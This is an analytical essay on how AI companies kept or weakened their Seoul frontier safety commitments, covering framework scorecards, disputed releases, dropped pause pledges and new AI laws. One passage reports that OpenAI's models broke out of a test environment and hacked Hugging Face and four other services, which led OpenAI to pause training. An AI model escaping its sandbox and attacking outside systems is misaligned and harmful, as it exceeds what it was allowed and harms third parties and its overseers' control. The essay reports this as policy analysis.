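The six companies with both conditions are also the top six, although Amazon ties with Microsoft after rounding. This mildly supports Garfinkel's hope that outsiders could judge the companies, since two groups read the same documents for different purposes and broadly agreed on which were stronger. The agreement is not complete. Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta because it also counted other things, such as research and model cards. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which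 came third.

Nearly all the companies set vague thresholds. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their danger levels, and typically wrote of "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI was a partial exception, since one of its thresholds was a model that let it make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this had taken in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. No company stated how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it refused to accept the risk, although OpenAI did define severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

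Stelling and colleagues also wrote that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse. That seems too harsh on xAI, whose one-in-twenty limit on restricted answers looks like such a standard.

No company scored above 50% on pausing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50%, but their frameworks all let them avoid a pause. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if it judges the added risk to be material and unjustified. At OpenAI the leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and at Anthropic the chief executive and one other officer made them. Bennett had complained eighteen months earlier that companies would judge themselves, and the companies had now written this into their frameworks.

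Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and both weakened some of their wording without explaining why. xAI's draft had stated that the company *would* immediately notify the police of an imminent threat, but the revised version stated only that it *may*. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outside teams attack its safeguards. Google DeepMind's earlier version had a threshold for models that sped up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0, from September 2025, referred instead to "historical rates" and gave no example. It also removed the names of the three internal councils that oversaw the framework, and now explicitly allowed Google DeepMind to weigh a model's risk against what competitors had already released.

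Stelling and colleagues concede that some of these changes may reflect learning, or may have altered only the public document. Outsiders cannot tell unless companies publish their reasons, which the Seoul companies had promised to do when their approach changed. Anthropic did explain at length why it dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026.

Independent oversight was the other large gap. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic had a senior officer whose job was clearly to carry out the framework. G42 promised yearly external audits and Anthropic roughly yearly ones, but Anthropic's auditors would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

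### Is the field just young?

Defenders can fairly object that the companies were marked against industries such as nuclear power, which developed their methods over decades, often after accidents. Stelling and colleagues call their own criteria aspirational. They also scored documents rather than conduct, so a careless company with a well-written framework could outscore a careful one that publishes little. A company could even earn marks for a threshold that is far too high, because the criteria give credit for having one.

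The defence can also point out that most of these documents didn't exist before Seoul. Three signatories had frameworks at the time, and in September 2024 *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted only four companies with one. Seven of the original signatories then produced theirs by March 2025, several in the last days before the deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline. No further signatory appeared on METR's list in the following nine months, which suggests that the deadline had prompted the earlier frameworks and that companies that ignored it felt little pressure afterwards.

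The field's youth excuses some of the low scores but not others. SaferAI took the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion and combined them into a hypothetical framework. It scored 54%, three times the median, using only practices that companies had already published. For risk analysis, the best existing practices reached only 39%, and here the excuse is good, because nobody yet knows how to reliably estimate the chance that a model helps to cause a pandemic. For governance, they reached 75%, while the median company scored 20%. The excuse is weaker here, because banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and AI companies could appoint them without any scientific advance.

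The imaginary framework also calls for some caution, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score came from outside the five leading developers. Perhaps the leaders could learn from smaller companies, or perhaps companies find it easier to promise strict controls on dangerous models if they are unlikely to build any.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that how to judge a framework depends on its purpose. A loose document may be better than a rigid one for helping a company learn to manage risk, but it is much worse for letting outsiders hold the company to account. The Seoul signatories had agreed to be accountable and publicly transparent, so they can't defend their frameworks only as a way to learn. The newness of the frameworks should also become a weaker excuse over time. In July 2026, the highest grade for a safety framework in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer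 2026* (2026) was a B-, though from different graders using a different scale.

### The White House promises as a comparison

The earlier commitments to the White House, which sixteen companies had made by July 2024, offer a rough check on whether companies do what they say. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. A company got a point for each action that its own public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed it had taken.

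The average score was about 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

Comparing this 53% with SaferAI's 18% does not show that companies kept the White House promises better, because Wang and colleagues gave a full point for adequate public evidence of an action, while SaferAI graded written plans against an ideal. The zeros on model weights are also ambiguous. Companies had promised to guard the weights but not to describe how, and a firm with excellent security might prefer not to disclose its methods.

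Ten of the sixteen companies also signed at Seoul, counting Nvidia, which joined later. The study is therefore some evidence of how half the Seoul signatories behaved under a similar arrangement that had no system for monitoring the promises. It can't show whether they kept their Seoul promises, because the White House had not asked for thresholds or pauses and the researchers stopped collecting evidence six weeks before the Paris deadline.

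That cut-off does allow one before-and-after comparison. Five Seoul signatories (Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta and Nvidia) were among the eleven companies with no points on model weights at the end of 2024. By March 2025, METR had found security measures for model weights in the new frameworks of Cohere, Meta and Nvidia. The Seoul deadline therefore probably got three companies to write down something they had not disclosed before, though not always much. SaferAI gave Meta 10% for its security measures, against 74% for Amazon, which had written nearly three pages of details such as its encryption standards.

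## Disputed conduct, weakened pledges and new laws, March 2025 to December 2026

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris deadline, and published nothing that day about the model's safety tests. The argument that followed is the best-documented dispute over whether a signatory broke a specific Seoul commitment.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dates come from PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development:

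- 25 March: anyone can use the model free of charge, with no safety information.
- 3 April: Google's head of product for Gemini explains that there is no model card because the release is "experimental".
- 9 April: Fortune asks whether UK AISI took part in the testing, and Google does not answer.
- 16 April: Google publishes a model card that doesn't mention outside testing.
- 28 April: Google revises the card to mention outside testers, but doesn't name them.

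TIME reported that the April revision added 17 pages on specific tests, in which Google found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The "experimental" label is a poor excuse for the delay. Google described such releases as limited trials before a proper launch, but it had already opened this one to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive and signed by 60 British parliamentarians, accused the company of a "failure to honour" the commitments. (The online version now has 63 names.) The signatories cited the promises to assess risks before deployment (I), to be publicly transparent (VII) and to explain how outsiders are involved (VIII). They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable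 for safety reports, and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when. PauseAI's briefing was more careful than the letter, and alleged that Google had breached the spirit of promise I and the wording of promise VIII.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including Seoul, and that its models went through checks "including by U.K. AISI" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also had access to the model, but that UK AISI had received it only after the release on 25 March, too late for the institute's tests to inform the decision to release it.

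Zach Stein-Perlman initially doubted that Google had broken its commitments, because the promise to report a model's capabilities sets no deadline. After others pointed him to promises I and VIII, he agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied, but added that maybe he just didn't care much about these commitments.

He was right about the date. The case under promise I is also weak, since Google says it ran its own tests before release, and the text only says that companies should consider outside results "as appropriate". UK AISI is also not part of Google's home government. The case under promise VIII is stronger, because Google avoided a direct question in April and answered it only in August. Yet that promise has no deadline either, and it could be read as asking for a general account of outside testing rather than one for each model. Complying with these promises five months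 late is hard to call a clear breach of such loose wording, but it is not much use to anyone deciding whether to trust the model in the meantime. Pressure from a campaign group, 60 politicians and a magazine did eventually get an answer, as Garfinkel had hoped public pressure would.

Other signatories had similar lapses. By late August 2025 xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul definition of frontier AI allows that argument. OpenAI did better in at least one later case. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has separate sections on evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research.

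### Four weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their promises to pause. Dropping such a promise is more serious than publishing a report late, since a late report can still be published. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had signed at Seoul but still had no published framework 17 months after the deadline. These are the clearest breaches on record, because the promise had a date and anyone can see that the documents are missing.

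For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The reviewers chose how to weight the indicators and could not verify what the companies told them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The section on frameworks also borrows SaferAI's criteria, so low marks there don't independently confirm SaferAI's own. These limitations don't matter much for the finding on pauses, because readers can check it by comparing old and new documents.

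The evidence is weakest for Google DeepMind and Meta. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had backslid. But in December 2025 METR credited both companies with conditions for halting, so either the companies changed their frameworks after that or the reviewer gave less credit than METR did for hedged wording.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to state that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI presented this as a response to shifts at the frontier and said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed what the framework obliges OpenAI to do and reached the conclusion stated in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk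 mitigation practices*.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic went furthest in weakening its pledges and gave the fullest explanation. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

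Anthropic mainly cited a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in remarks quoted by PC Gamer.

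In an accompanying post, Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the tests could no longer establish how great the risk was. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it found the evidence too uncertain and the political climate hostile to regulation. It also doubted that any company could reach the highest levels of security alone.

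Karnofsky had described the weakness of these tests in 2024. He later led the work on version 3.0, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. They report another of Anthropic's arguments, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a very costly pause.

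Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but mostly came round to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the policy's new risk reports, which are due every three to six months and cover some models used only inside the company. Stein-Perlman had complained in 2024 that the Seoul text ignored internal use. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the extra reporting. They also thought that if the problem really was collective action, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for regulation.

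Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has catastrophic risk under control, it also promises to wait until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where an unconditional commitment to pause would matter most.

By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but no company had offered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such call depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on verifiable terms.

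### Breach or permitted revision?

The answer depends on an awkward sentence in the Seoul text. In AGORA's copy, the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve", provided that they publish their reasons. On a generous reading, the eight promises are the approaches. A company could then revise even the pause commitment, as long as it still manages risks effectively and explains the change. Anthropic did explain its change.

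On the narrower reading, a company must keep the promises but may change how it does so. This seems the better reading, because promise IV makes little sense as a commitment for "the extreme" if a company may drop it when that case becomes more likely, and the UK government's 2024 announcement mentioned no exception for competition. On this reading, the text of Anthropic's new policy conflicts with promise IV, which requires a process under which development continues only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold. Anthropic would have breached the pause commitment itself only if it had built or released a model despite judging its risks intolerable, and there is no public evidence that it has.

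A company can also avoid the conflict. The Seoul text lets signatories define thresholds by any relevant risk factor, which could include what competitors have already released. If a company counts only the danger that its model *adds*, a reckless rival raises the limit for everyone, and the company can keep promise IV to the letter while releasing a model it would once have held back. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's references to rivals all tend towards this approach. It is a fairly serious flaw in the text that these references are easier to reconcile with it than Anthropic's more candid position.

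### OpenAI's pause

The strongest evidence on the other side came a month after the index. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

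OpenAI paused training because of both the hack and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing at that point, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI released Astra within days, with stronger safeguards.

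Jamie Moles had asked in 2024 to see a company publicly hold back a specific system for a specific reason. This case comes close, even though OpenAI's framework supposedly guaranteed nothing. It is an imperfect test, because OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure that would have pushed it to stop and tighten security with or without a framework. Some Astra training also continued throughout, and OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, as Promise IV allows.

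### From framework to legal duty

By then, some governments no longer relied on promises alone. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them a way to show they comply. The Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs the code. A company that signs must write a safety framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, and report on each model it covers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. These powers are close to what Matt Davies wanted, except that a developer doesn't need approval before it releases a model.

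California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is milder. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under this law, Google would have had to release Gemini 2.5 Pro with most of the information the 60 parliamentarians asked for. But California officials cannot reject a company's threshold as too lax, and $1 million is very little to Google. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes a justification, much as the Seoul commitments allow.

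Companies have responded by writing separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to address the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. The law will probably enforce the more modest document, while the ambitious promises stay voluntary.

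New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Life Institute also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among the state laws in force or forthcoming.

### Did Seoul influence these laws?

The laws came after the Seoul commitments, but that alone does little to show that the commitments led to them. The EU's member states gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the commitments were announced, so the commitments can't have inspired the Act's basic duties. At most, they influenced the code of practice that filled in the details.

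There is better evidence that the *frameworks* mattered. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already made it industry practice to publish frameworks, but that not all of those developers reported enough. Williams and Freund call the frameworks a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. Anthropic makes a similar claim, though it has an obvious interest in taking credit. But Anthropic traces the influence to its own 2023 policy, and OpenAI's legal framework cites METR's original proposal for such policies, both of which predate the Seoul commitments.

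Seoul's contribution was probably indirect. Its deadline prompted more companies to publish frameworks, and a legislature can more easily call a practice normal when many large companies follow it. This plausible link supports Karnofsky's hope that law would follow practice, but it is far from proof that California or Brussels would have acted differently without the summit.

### Britain, the host without a law

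Britain, which obtained the promises, has not made them law. During the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle, who soon afterwards became technology secretary, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for an AI law to stay closer to the Trump administration, according to TIME.

In October 2026 ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The following month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access or stop a model.

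On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his argument that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone. Davies warned about this bargaining weakness in 2024, and a minister has now given it as the reason not to legislate. A discretionary power to inspect would still be a real change if Parliament passes it.

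### Another White House pledge

The US federal government went back to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to a one-page, four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, third-party assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress.

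President Donald Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement is stronger on outside scrutiny than Seoul's promise VIII, which required only an explanation. The published accounts of the agreement mention no thresholds and no promise to pause. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it.

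Adam Cantwell-Corn's theory that industries use self-regulation to stave off laws fits US federal policy better than California's or the European Union's. Duball calls the pledge a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress can't agree on. Trump's opposition did not depend on the pledge, so the pledge may be more a result of the deadlock than a cause. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the pledge "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders.
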